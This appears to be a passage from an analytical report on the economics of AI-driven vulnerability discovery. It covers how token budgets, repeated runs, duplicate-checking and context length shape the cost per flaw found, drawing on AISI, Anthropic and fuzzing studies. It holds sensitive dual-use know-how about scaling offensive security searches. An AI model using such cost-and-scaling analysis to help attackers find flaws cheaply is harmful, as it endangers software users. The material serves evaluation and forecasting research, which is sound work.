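
The log-linear formula gives an estimate of the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success. If most attempts fail and use their whole budget B, the number of tokens per success is about B / (a + b log₂ B). Setting the derivative to zero puts the minimum at a success rate of b / ln 2, or about 1.44b. In AISI's example, b is 5.4 percentage points, so the minimum is at a success rate of about 8%, which the model would reach with a budget of about 2.9 million tokens. It would then use about 37 million tokens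 per success, compared with up to 167 million at the 50-million-token budget.

This calculation favors small budgets partly because the tasks solved within them are the easy ones. A task that always needs 30 million tokens will never be solved in attempts of 2.9 million, however many attempts the attacker pays for. The cheapest budget is therefore suited to forecasting how many flaws a given sum will uncover, and a much larger one to forecasting the hardest flaw a model can find.

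Dollar figures also go out of date quickly. Irregular notes that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and recommends reporting token counts alongside prices. For tasks that no run has solved, it recommends reporting how much the evaluators spent before giving up, since giving up after spending $10,000 is very different from giving up after $2.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

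To predict the token budget for a task that no model has tried, a forecaster needs a measure of its difficulty. For 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software engineering tasks from METR, AISI compared the time each task takes a skilled human with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. Tasks that take humans longer needed more tokens even in these most efficient runs. AISI takes this as a sign that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, and that the extra tokens used on long tasks are not just waste.

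AISI describes the relation between tokens and human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but does not state which quantity grows as a power of the other. The natural reading, that tokens grow as human time raised to that power, is hard to reconcile with AISI's other figures. Under that reading, a task ten times as long would need 5 to 10 times as many tokens. But AISI also says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so if a one-minute task used 5,000 tokens, an hour-long task would use only 300,000, even with an exponent of 1.0.

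The examples fit better if human time grows as a power of tokens, rather than the reverse. With an exponent of 0.7, tokens then grow as time to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The table shows what each reading implies, starting from 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task.

| How tokens grow | One-hour task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| As time to the power 0.7 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| In proportion to time | 300,000 | 12 million |
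| As time to the power 1.43 | 1.7 million | 340 million |
| AISI's examples | Millions | Billions |

Even the steepest version gives a figure below billions of tokens for a task that takes a person a working week, so the examples may be loose approximations, or they may describe typical runs rather than those that used the fewest tokens. AISI mentions a test in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken a human engineer weeks. AISI has announced a paper on this work, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

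If AISI did fit tokens to human time, the exponent could be too low for two reasons. Many of the human times are estimates, and random errors in them flatten the fitted line. The comparison also leaves out tasks that no agent solved within its budget, and those are probably the long tasks that need the most tokens. Until AISI publishes the details, it is safest to assume that a task ten times as long needs between 5 and 27 times as many tokens.

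The corporate cyber range offers a rough check on how token use grows with task length. No model that AISI tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI now estimates that the attack would take an expert about 20 hours, up from 14 in its earlier study. If a one-hour task needs 1.7 million tokens, a 20-hour task would need about 34 million with tokens growing in proportion to time, and about 120 million with an exponent of 1.43. This single case favors proportional growth, but only if 1.7 million is about right for a one-hour task.

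On any of these readings, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which shortens a model's measured time horizon and can change the trend fitted to a series of models. Tasks that vary widely in length will also vary widely in the tokens they need, which helps explain the log-linear pattern.

### When a model can check its own work

AISI finds that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If a test shows that one idea is wrong, the agent can use its next tokens to try another. Without such a check, it may stick with a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

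Raising the token budget helps much less in medicine than in security. HealthBench grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by physicians. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget there from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, the average score rose by only 0.3 points. Models that received no feedback often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested the effect of feedback directly. Each model could submit many answers to a question. In one condition, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without.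 The effect of feedback on the other three benchmarks was not statistically significant.

Models that can run code don't always gain much from a larger token budget. Models can run code in SWE-Bench Pro, yet raising the budget from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points. The gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that going from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software engineering tests, including SWE-Bench Pro. The curve flattens only at high budgets, after the model has solved most of the tasks it can.

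AISI's security tasks give unusually clear feedback, because retrieving the hidden string confirms success. In a search for memory flaws, a crash gives similar feedback. Flaws in a program's business rules usually cause no crash, so log-linear gains from a larger token budget are less plausible for them.

### Where more tokens bring little

Even in security, success sometimes stops rising as the token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on the corporate range and found that two had stopped improving before 100 million tokens, although AISI's range study had reported no plateau and a later AISI post said that performance would likely keep improving beyond that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have stopped because the remaining steps were too hard for it. Mythos Preview stopped at a high average, with few steps left to gain. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training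 Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds plateaus past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examines.

A model can run out of tokens without being close to success. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that in a joint testing exercise that included Cybench, one model, Model E, used up its whole budget on about 81% of the tasks it failed, but a substantially larger budget brought only a negligible improvement.

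Defensive work may benefit less than attack from a larger budget. Kassianik and colleagues also had models search system logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated security incidents. Doubling the limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. However, the run with the higher limit cost less in total, $39.29 against $43.50, so the lower limit probably hadn't constrained most attempts. Because the model did not use the larger allowance, the result is weaker evidence that extra spending doesn't help than if the model had spent more and gained nothing.

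The most direct evidence on vulnerability discovery suggests that a larger budget helps only a little. *Discovery or Memorization?* tests models on 132 flaws in business rules, such as one that let an ordinary user create an access token for an administrator. In the main test, each attempt had 20 minutes and $5. Yang and colleagues, who built the test, then chose ten flaws that all six of their agents had missed, added two newer models, and allowed 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. Of 160 planned attempts, 8 succeeded and the model developers' safeguards blocked 21. Five of the eight successes came within the original limits, so only three needed the extra budget.

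Every agent had already failed on these ten flaws, making them the hardest available, so larger budgets might help more with an average flaw. The records of the failed runs show how a model can waste tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol spent an hour and $27.62 on one program, testing ideas about password resets and two-factor authentication that had nothing to do with the flaw. Kimi K2.6 used 138 tool calls on another, repeatedly returning to guesses about old vulnerabilities and making up catalogue numbers for them.

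Such loops are common in other fields too. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. This rule ended 92% to 100% of the runs without feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. It may partly explain why success stayed flat on these tests, since a stopped run could not use the rest of its token budget. A scaffold that detected the repetition and suggested a new approach might do better.

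In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how agents use tokens when searching for memory flaws. They ran four agents on ten CyberGym tasks, with and without four methods meant to save money, for a total of 200 runs. The agents received the source code, the place where the program accepts input and brief notes on the input format, but no description of the flaw. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens. Working out what the flaw was and how to trigger it took only 17.3%, yet this was the most common obstacle in the 67 runs that failed. 38 of those runs had no recorded test of a candidate input, so the agent never got the feedback that makes long runs productive.

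Of three agents that used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in different scaffolds, the one that spent the least did best. Without any of the money-saving methods, OpenCode triggered a crash in all ten tasks for a total of $8.58, while the agent published with Cybench did so in five for $49.34 and EnIGMA in five for $21.06. Lu and colleagues suggest that the two weaker agents may have lost useful information when they cut off the older parts of a run. High spending is also partly a result of failure, because an agent that finds the flaw early can stop. A forecaster who compares spending with success across finished runs could therefore wrongly conclude that using more tokens lowers success. To measure the effect of the budget, the forecaster has to compare success at different budgets with the same model, scaffold and tasks.

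*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 14 open-ended problems in programming and machine learning, none of them in security, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The agents could submit solutions throughout a run, and each solution received a numerical score. At first, some agents improved faster by continuing a run than they would have by starting again and keeping the best result. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining less on average from continuing than would be expected from fresh attempts.

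## Repeated searches and the cost of each vulnerability found

Someone who starts new runs instead of prolonging an old one needs to know how the chance of success grows with the number of runs. Suppose one run finds a particular flaw with probability p, and so misses it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, k of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

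pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run independently finds the vulnerability with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one find takes k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs. That is about 36 runs when p is 0.08 and about 298 when p is 0.01. For small p, k is about 3/p. The average wait for the first find is only 1/p runs (12.5 and 100 here), so a budget that gives a 95% chance of a find has to be about three times the average cost.

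The formula applies to one flaw, and it can be badly wrong if p is an average over several. Suppose that on each run a model has a probability of 0.16 of finding each flaw in half of a test set, and can never find the flaws in the other half. Its average success rate is 0.08, but after 36 runs it will have found about 50% of the flaws, not the 95% that the formula gives. Real results look more like this example than like the formula. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in four different scaffolds, each with a success rate of roughly 9%. Four independent attempts with a 9% chance on every task would together solve about 31% of the tasks, but the four scaffolds together solved 18.4%.

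The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* gives a similar pair of figures for new vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one in about 5% of single attempts, and in more than a third of projects when the test was repeated. If the chance were 5% in every project, the model would find one in 34% of projects after only 8 attempts and in 79% after 30, the largest number Anthropic used when it tested the same model on Cybench. A forecaster who knows only the single-attempt average will therefore tend to overestimate how much repetition helps.

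### A program with many flaws

In a real program, some flaws are far easier to find than others. If a run finds flaw i with probability pᵢ, then n runs find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of different flaws found:

distinct finds after n runs = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a program has 40 flaws in four groups of ten. A single run finds each flaw in the first group with probability 0.1, in the second with 0.01, in the third with 0.001 and in the fourth with 0.0001. After 100 runs, a searcher can expect to have found all ten flaws in the first group, 6.3 in the second, 1.0 in the third and 0.1 in the fourth, or 17.4 in total.

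| Runs | Hits, including repeats | Different flaws found | Runs per new flaw since the previous row | Different flaws found if every p is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 111 | 17.4 | 9 | 27.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,111 | 27.3 | 91 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 11,110 | 36.3 | 995 | 40.0 |

Each tenfold increase in runs adds nine or ten flaws, so each new flaw costs about ten times as much as in the previous row. At $20 per run, a new flaw costs about $180 between the 10th and 100th runs and almost $20,000 between the 1,000th and 10,000th.

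The last column shows a better model that is ten times as likely to find each flaw. Its results are almost the same as the older model's one row further down, because (1 − 10p)ⁿ and (1 − p)¹⁰ⁿ are both close to e^(−10pn) when p is small. The better model therefore does in 10 runs what the older one does in about 100, so it is worth up to ten times the price per run. It also produces the same 111 hits, so it doesn't reduce the work of sorting out repeats.

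The equivalence fails for any flaw that the older model cannot find, however many times it searches. It also fails if the improvement is uneven, for example if a new model is twice as good at finding easy flaws and fifty times as good at finding hard ones.

### The cost of new flaws in fuzzing

Fuzzing shows the same pattern on real programs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They calculated how more machines would have performed by scaling down the recorded times, so that a crash after 64 minutes on one machine counted as a crash after one minute on 64 machines. This ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so it overstates how well large numbers of them would perform. Even so, finding each new vulnerability required multiplying the number of machines. On 25 programs with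 one known vulnerability each, the number of additional vulnerabilities found rose almost linearly with each doubling of the number of machines.

Finding the same flaws again required far fewer extra machines. By the same calculation, 512 machines would need less than a minute to reproduce 166 crashes that took one machine almost six hours. Each doubling of the number of machines halves the time needed to find known flaws but adds only a fixed number of new ones.

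Böhme and Falk explain this with the same sum as above. It produces a straight line only when the probabilities are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude, as they are in the invented program. If all 40 flaws had p = 0.01, a searcher would find 3.8 after 10 runs, 25.4 after 100 and all 40 after 1,000. Additional runs would find many more flaws for a while and then none. The fuzzing data also contain exceptions. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more of the code than 8 did, while on the XML library libxml2 coverage rose unexpectedly at high machine counts.

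It is uncertain how well the fuzzing law applies to language models. A model that reads the code can target a rare condition that random inputs would almost never meet, such as FFmpeg's frame with 65,536 slices. Carlini and colleagues also assign each agent a different file so that the agents don't find the same bug hundreds of times. Both should help models find bugs faster than fuzzing does. But the agents start with the most promising files, so later runs should still find less. Anthropic gives only a total for its thousand runs on OpenBSD, with no counts after 10 or 100 runs, so outsiders can't check whether the finds followed the law.

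### Estimating how many flaws remain

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many insect species live in a rainforest from a limited sample. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing. The main idea is that species seen only once or twice contain most of the information about species not yet seen. If f₁ species have appeared exactly once in n samples and f₂ exactly twice, then

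chance that the next sample is new ≈ f₁ / n

number of unseen species ≈ ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Böhme's example is a week of fuzzing on the image library libjpeg-turbo, in which each "species" is a different path through the program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 of them twice. The first formula gives a chance of 7 in a million that the next input finds a new path. The second gives about 1,430 unseen paths, for a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice, the estimated total had fallen to about 5,200. The fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low. The estimated total was by then 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

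Predictions about the next few samples are more reliable than estimates of the total. After 100 runs on the invented program with 40 flaws, a searcher would on average have found 4.7 flaws exactly once and 1.9 exactly twice. The first formula then predicts a new flaw about every 21 runs, which is correct. The second predicts that about 6 flaws remain, but almost 23 do, because the hardest flaws are so rare that they seldom turn up in 100 runs. Böhme cites ecologists' advice to extrapolate to no more than twice the current sample. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) tests twelve of the many rival formulas for the total.

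These estimates also cover only flaws that the same searcher could eventually find. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 open-source projects without any hints. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common, so 21 were found by one model and 4 by both. If the two models are treated as two samples, the second formula gives an estimate of about 28 remaining. Claude Mythos Preview later caused 595 crashes in Anthropic's test on a similar collection of projects. The comparison is loose because crashes are not confirmed zero-days, but 28 was probably far too low, since the formula leaves out flaws that only a better model would find.

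### Published costs per find

The best-known cost figure comes from Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) interpret "several dozen" as 24 to 48. The average cost per finding would then be less than $833 for 24 findings, or less than $417 for 48.

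The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. If it was the only one of the thousand runs to find the flaw, the best estimate of p is 0.001. A 95% chance of finding the flaw would then require about 3,000 runs, at a cost of up to $60,000. But the true p could easily be several times higher or lower, because this estimate rests on a single success.

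Finding the next new flaw also costs more than the average. In the invented program, a thousand runs at $20 each find 27.3 flaws at an average of about $730, which happens to fall within the range for OpenBSD. Finding one more new flaw would cost about $4,400.

Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg and found several important vulnerabilities. By April 2026 the developers had fixed three of them in a new release, so the cost was about $3,300 per fixed flaw. That figure will fall as they fix others. Anthropic did not publish the cost of the Firefox search, but Ben Asher and colleagues spent about $4,000 on their exploitation attempts, or $2,000 for each of the two working exploits. They estimate that exploiting a flaw costs about ten times as much as finding one, which implies a cost of roughly $200 to find a flaw.

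Costs are lower on test tasks because every program is known to contain a flaw, whereas real software has many places with nothing to find. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the cheapest agent cost 86 cents per successful task and the most expensive almost $10. Wang and colleagues searched 1,748 programs from the 431 projects. If each program got one run, GPT-4.1 took about 250 runs per confirmed zero-day and GPT-5 about 80.

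All these figures cover only the cost of running the models. They leave out the cost of the researchers who built the scaffolds and the people who checked the results.

### False alarms and majority votes

Repeated runs also produce more false alarms. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which 5 are vulnerable, and a model flags each vulnerable function half the time and each safe one 2% of the time. One run flags an average of 2.5 vulnerable functions and 20 safe ones. After ten runs, the model has almost certainly flagged all 5 vulnerable functions, but it has also flagged about 182 safe ones.

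Real models have done much worse than 2%. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models judge functions in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions as vulnerable, and OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. Both models date from early 2025, and neither had to cause a crash to prove that a flagged function was vulnerable.

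A common remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep the majority answer. Nie and colleagues tried this with VulnLLM-R, a small model they trained to judge whether code is vulnerable. They compared 1, 4, 8 and 16 answers per question. More answers did not consistently help, and the gains became minimal beyond 4 to 16 answers.

Majority voting reinforces whatever answer a model usually gives. If 15 independent answers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 21% of the time. In practice, the answers are not fully independent, since many of VulnLLM-R's false alarms came from missing context, which asking the model again does not supply. A vote would also discard a flaw that the model notices in one run out of a hundred, and repeated searching is meant to catch such flaws.

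Nie and colleagues conclude that vulnerability detection does not need the extra samples that help with mathematics and general coding. This is reasonable for a model that judges a fixed piece of code without running it. It does not apply to searches where a crash can confirm a flaw, because one successful run is enough, even if many others fail. Carlini and colleagues had seen no false positives in FFmpeg when they published their account, because AddressSanitizer confirmed each flaw.

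### Duplicates and human review

Even after a crash is confirmed, researchers must work out whether it reveals a new vulnerability. Of the 759 CyberGym inputs that crashed even the repaired programs, only 35 still crashed the latest versions. Wang and colleagues traced the causes by hand, removed duplicates, and were left with 9 previously unknown vulnerabilities. That is about one for every four crashes in the latest versions, which is a fairer figure than one for every 84 of the original crashes, because many of those may have come from real flaws that developers had since fixed. In the later search without hints, GPT-5's 56 crashes led to 22 zero-days and GPT-4.1's 16 led to 7, or one for every two or three crashes.

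Duplicates become a larger problem as a search continues. In the invented program, a thousand runs produce 1,111 hits but only about 27 different flaws. Having a specialist spend an hour checking every hit, at $150 an hour, would cost about $167,000, more than eight times the $20,000 spent on the model. If software merged the duplicates first, the checking would cost about $4,100.

Pesoli and colleagues estimate the cost of an accepted vulnerability by adding the costs of searching and checking, then dividing by the number of reports that turn out to be real security problems. Anthropic's 112 Firefox reports led to 22 accepted vulnerabilities, or one for every 5.1 reports. Pesoli and colleagues assume that checking a report takes between half an hour and two hours and costs $100 to $250 an hour, which would add $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Although these inputs are assumed rather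 than measured, they suggest that paying people to check reports could easily cost as much as running the model.

In the Firefox search, Claude Opus 4.6 also found crashes faster than Ben Asher and colleagues could check them. While they were confirming and submitting their first flaw, it found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without confirming each report. This sped up the search but moved much of the checking to Mozilla's engineers.

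Anthropic later had a much longer queue. Its disclosure dashboard lists 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first. The company calls human review the rate-limiting step. The security company VulnCheck calculated that 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer five months into Project Glasswing.

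Models can help people decide which reports to check first. Carlini and colleagues report that contractors who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. These figures don't show how many serious flaws the model rated too low to send for review.

The cost of human checking limits how far the total cost can fall as models get cheaper. Suppose a search like the one on Firefox cost $20,000, and each of its 112 reports took an hour to check at $150 an hour. Each of the 22 accepted vulnerabilities would cost about $1,670. If the search became ten times cheaper and the cost of checking stayed the same, the cost per vulnerability would fall only to about $850.

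## Context length and the amount of code a model can examine

A model will usually recognize a flaw only if the relevant code is in its context window, however many times it is run. A missing length check can be visible in a few lines of one function, but other flaws depend on code in different places. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, give an example from libgit2, a library for managing versions of source code. When one function receives an empty packet, it reports success but returns no data. This is harmless if the calling code checks for missing data, but one caller, in a different file, does not. Someone who reads only one of the two files cannot tell whether the code is safe.

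Flaws can also depend on timing, or on the state of an exchange between two machines. Heelan found one by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. It appears when a client that has already logged in starts to log in again. The server deletes its record of the user, but other code can still use the deleted record, an error called a use-after-free. The zero-day that o3 later found in ksmbd occurs when one connection logs off and deletes the record while another is still using it. Heelan's proposed fix for the first flaw overlooked the possibility of a second connection, which some of o3's reports on that flaw took into account.

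### How much code fits in a window

Heelan's shorter test input had about 3,300 lines of code and about 27,000 tokens, or roughly 8 tokens per line, which gives a rough idea of how much code fits in a context window. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) lists windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens for older models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes for three newer ones.

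| Model | Context window (tokens) | Lines of code at 8 tokens per line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 16,000 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 1 million | 125,000 |

The real capacity is smaller because instructions, test results and the model's reasoning share the window with the code. A program of 300,000 lines, a typical size in CyberGym, would need about 2.4 million tokens. Each million lines of Linux would need about 8 million tokens, eight times the largest window in the table.

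### Longer inputs can hide a flaw

In May 2025, Heelan tested o3 without tools, giving it all the code in a single prompt and asking it to look for use-after-free flaws. The 27,000-token input contained the code that handles one type of request, the functions it calls, and the code that receives requests. o3 found the known login flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan then included the code for every type of request, bringing the input to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. With this input, o3 found the flaw in 1 of 100 runs. If the longer input made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

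The short input used about 340,000 input tokens per success, and the long one 10 million. This comparison favors the short input, because Heelan already knew which request handler contained the flaw. Someone who didn't know would have to search every handler, and with about 30 handlers of this size, the two methods would use the same number of input tokens. With the long input, o3 also found the zero-day, which was in the logoff code that the short input left out.

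The security company Intruder quotes an August 2025 post saying that GPT-5 could reliably find the login flaw when two code-analysis tools helped select the code. The post gives no hit rate. GPT-5 is also newer than o3, so the improvement can't be attributed to the code selection alone.

Sovrano and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, on three common flaws in web software. They moved the same flawed code to different positions in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters. In the larger files, the models tended to miss flaws near the end, and their wrong guesses clustered near the beginning. A file of 25,000 characters is about 6,400 tokens, or 5% of GPT-4o's window, so a model can miss flaws even in code that fits easily in its window. One possible explanation is that most flaws in real files occur in the first 10,000 characters, and the models had learned to look there.

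A longer input can also help. In *Data and Context Matter*, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to classify single functions as vulnerable or safe. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the flaws and raises few false alarms. Increasing the maximum input from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised the score from 84.7% to 94.2% for one version of the model UniXcoder and from 88.8% to 94.7% for another. At 8 tokens per line, a 512-token limit cuts off a function after about line 64. But the labels in the test data, a collection called BigVul, are unreliable. Safdar and colleagues cite a manual inspection that found only about 25% of them correct.

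These results are compatible. The classifiers improved because the shorter limit had removed code they needed, whereas o3 received almost 9,000 extra lines that it did not need to find the known flaw. All three experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated them on the leading models of 2026.

Lira and colleagues ran the closest newer test, giving four small models 509 vulnerable functions, either alone or with the functions that call them or that they call. The additional code nearly doubled token use but did not consistently help. On the 237 functions available in both versions, adding the functions they call lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate from 74% to 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 98% with or without the additional code. However, every function in the test was vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%.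 GPT-4.1 Mini's drop could therefore mean that it became less likely to flag any function, not worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

Two other tests, neither about security, suggest that long inputs still cause problems. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the position of information affects answers to questions about long code, even with million-token windows. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), models had to predict a program's output from selected pieces of its code. Raising the amount of code from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens improved the score of Qwen-2.5-14B from 36.0% to 40.3%, but lowered the score of its coding version from 40.4% to 37.8%.

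### Adding a map of the code

A scaffold can give a model a short description of how distant parts of a program connect, instead of giving it more code. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested this in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* as part of a larger comparison of models. They used DeepSec, an open-source scaffold that selects suspicious files by matching simple patterns, has an agent investigate them, and then has the same model review its own reports in a new session. The agents received about 150 files from a production program that passes requests on to language models, and whose flaws were not public at the time. Galea Curmi and Wilde merged reports with the same cause, had a model from a different family review them, and required a working demonstration of each new flaw.

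The researchers first ran 24 combinations of a model and the software that operates it, twice each, without a map. Together, these runs found 265 distinct security flaws. GLM-5.3 found the most, averaging 121 per run, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found the fewest, averaging 11.5. The share of security reports that were false or could not be confirmed ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%. Some of these differences may come from the software operating the models, since the GPT models ran in Codex, the Claude models in Claude Code and many others in a simple command-line agent.

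The most expensive models did not find the most flaws. GPT-5.6 Luna found 105.5 flaws per run at 11 cents each, while GPT-5.5 found 86.5 at $1.25 each. One GPT-5.5 run therefore cost about as much as nine Luna runs. These costs combine actual charges with estimates from list prices, and exclude the independent review and the demonstrations.

Galea Curmi and Wilde then tested the effect of added context on four models. They used CodeQL, a tool that turns source code into a searchable database, to map which functions call each other, where outside input enters and which operations are risky. The map averaged about 2,400 tokens per batch of files, so the experiment tested the effect of well-chosen context rather than the ability to read long inputs. The table shows the average number of security flaws found per run and the cost per run.

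| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 ($99.70) | 86.5 ($108.20) | 80.0 ($107.30) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 ($6.40) | 91.5 ($19.90) | 87.0 ($5.10) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 ($13.30) | 71.5 ($70.80) | 42.0 ($24.10) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 ($0.12) | 21.0 ($0.22) | 25.5 ($0.25) |

The headline result is that the number of flaws found, weighted by severity, rose from the first column to the last by 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5. Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that weaker models benefit most from added context. But the two columns differ in both the prompt and the map, and the middle column shows that the prompt alone produced much of the gain. Adding the map to the detailed prompt helped only Gemma.

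These results are not good evidence that the map harmed GLM and Composer, because their runs with the map cost only about a third and a quarter as much, respectively, as their runs with the detailed prompt alone, which came from the earlier 24-way comparison. The models may have searched less, or the billing may have differed. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, whose costs barely changed. GPT-5.5 found 6.5 fewer flaws with the map, and Gemma found 4.5 more. Differences of this size could easily be chance, since each condition had only two runs and GPT-5.5's two runs with the detailed prompt alone found 91 and 82 flaws.

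A second test used 21 source files from CyberGym, each with a known flaw. The map raised the number found from 17 to 19 for Composer, 14 to 15 for GPT-5.5, 8 to 10 for GLM and 4 to 5 for Gemma. The gains are small and the flaws were already public, but all four models improved. In the main experiment, models given such maps found fewer secrets written to log files and more flaws in which outside input passes through several functions before it does harm.

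### Different runs and models find different flaws

The 24-way comparison also shows how much a single run misses. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in one run and 115 in the other, with 82 in common. Together, its two runs found 160 different flaws, which is more than any other model found but only 60% of the 265 flaws. Depending on the model, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws its two runs found together.

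The formula ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species gives a rough idea of how many more flaws further runs would find. In two runs, GLM-5.3 found 78 flaws once and 82 twice, which implies about 19 more that it could find, for a total of about 179. This estimate is probably too low because it is based on only two runs, but it suggests that changing the model uncovers flaws that rerunning the same model would find only slowly or not at all.

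Only 38 of the 265 flaws (14%) were found by just one model. The share was far higher in Echo's test, at 100 of 121 issues, but that test used three models instead of 24, so there were far fewer chances for a second model to find the same flaw.

When the models reviewed their own work, they also discarded real findings. In an audit of 12 models, they discarded 455 genuine flaws and ordinary bugs that they did not report elsewhere in the same run, and kept 3,979. A forecast based on the final reports would therefore miss about 10% of what the models had found.

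### Ways around a limited window

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) gives four reasons a model may fail to benefit from information: the information is out of reach, distorted, left out by poor selection, or present but unused. A larger context window puts more code within reach, but the model may leave more of it unused. Methods for working around a small window involve similar trade-offs.

A scaffold can split the code into pieces and have the model examine each separately. When Sovrano and colleagues split files into pieces of 500 to 6,500 characters, recall (the share of flaws found) rose by 37% on average. Part of this gain may arise because a model that judges more pieces has more chances to report something. False alarms also increased. For example, the models flagged a database query containing a user's text because the code that made the text safe was in another piece. Splitting can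 also hide a real flaw like the one in libgit2.

Retrieval means selecting the code that seems most relevant to a question and giving only that to the model. A code-search tool lets the agent look up functions as it needs them. Both save tokens, although each search query uses some, and both can miss a function that nobody suspects is relevant. In the scaffold study, GPT-5.5 used a tool for querying a map of the code in every batch but averaged 77.5 flaws per run, compared with 91.0 when it received a similar map at the start. Gemma used the tool in only 3 of 32 batches in each run, which limited how much the tool could help.

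Subagents are copies of a model that work on separate parts of a task, each with its own context window, and report back to a main agent. They can cover far more code than one agent, but the main agent sees only their reports. In the libgit2 example, one subagent might treat the missing data as harmless while another treats the data as always present. If neither report includes this detail, the main agent cannot connect the two. Salle and colleagues leave subagents to future work, and there is still little evidence of how subagents affect vulnerability discovery.

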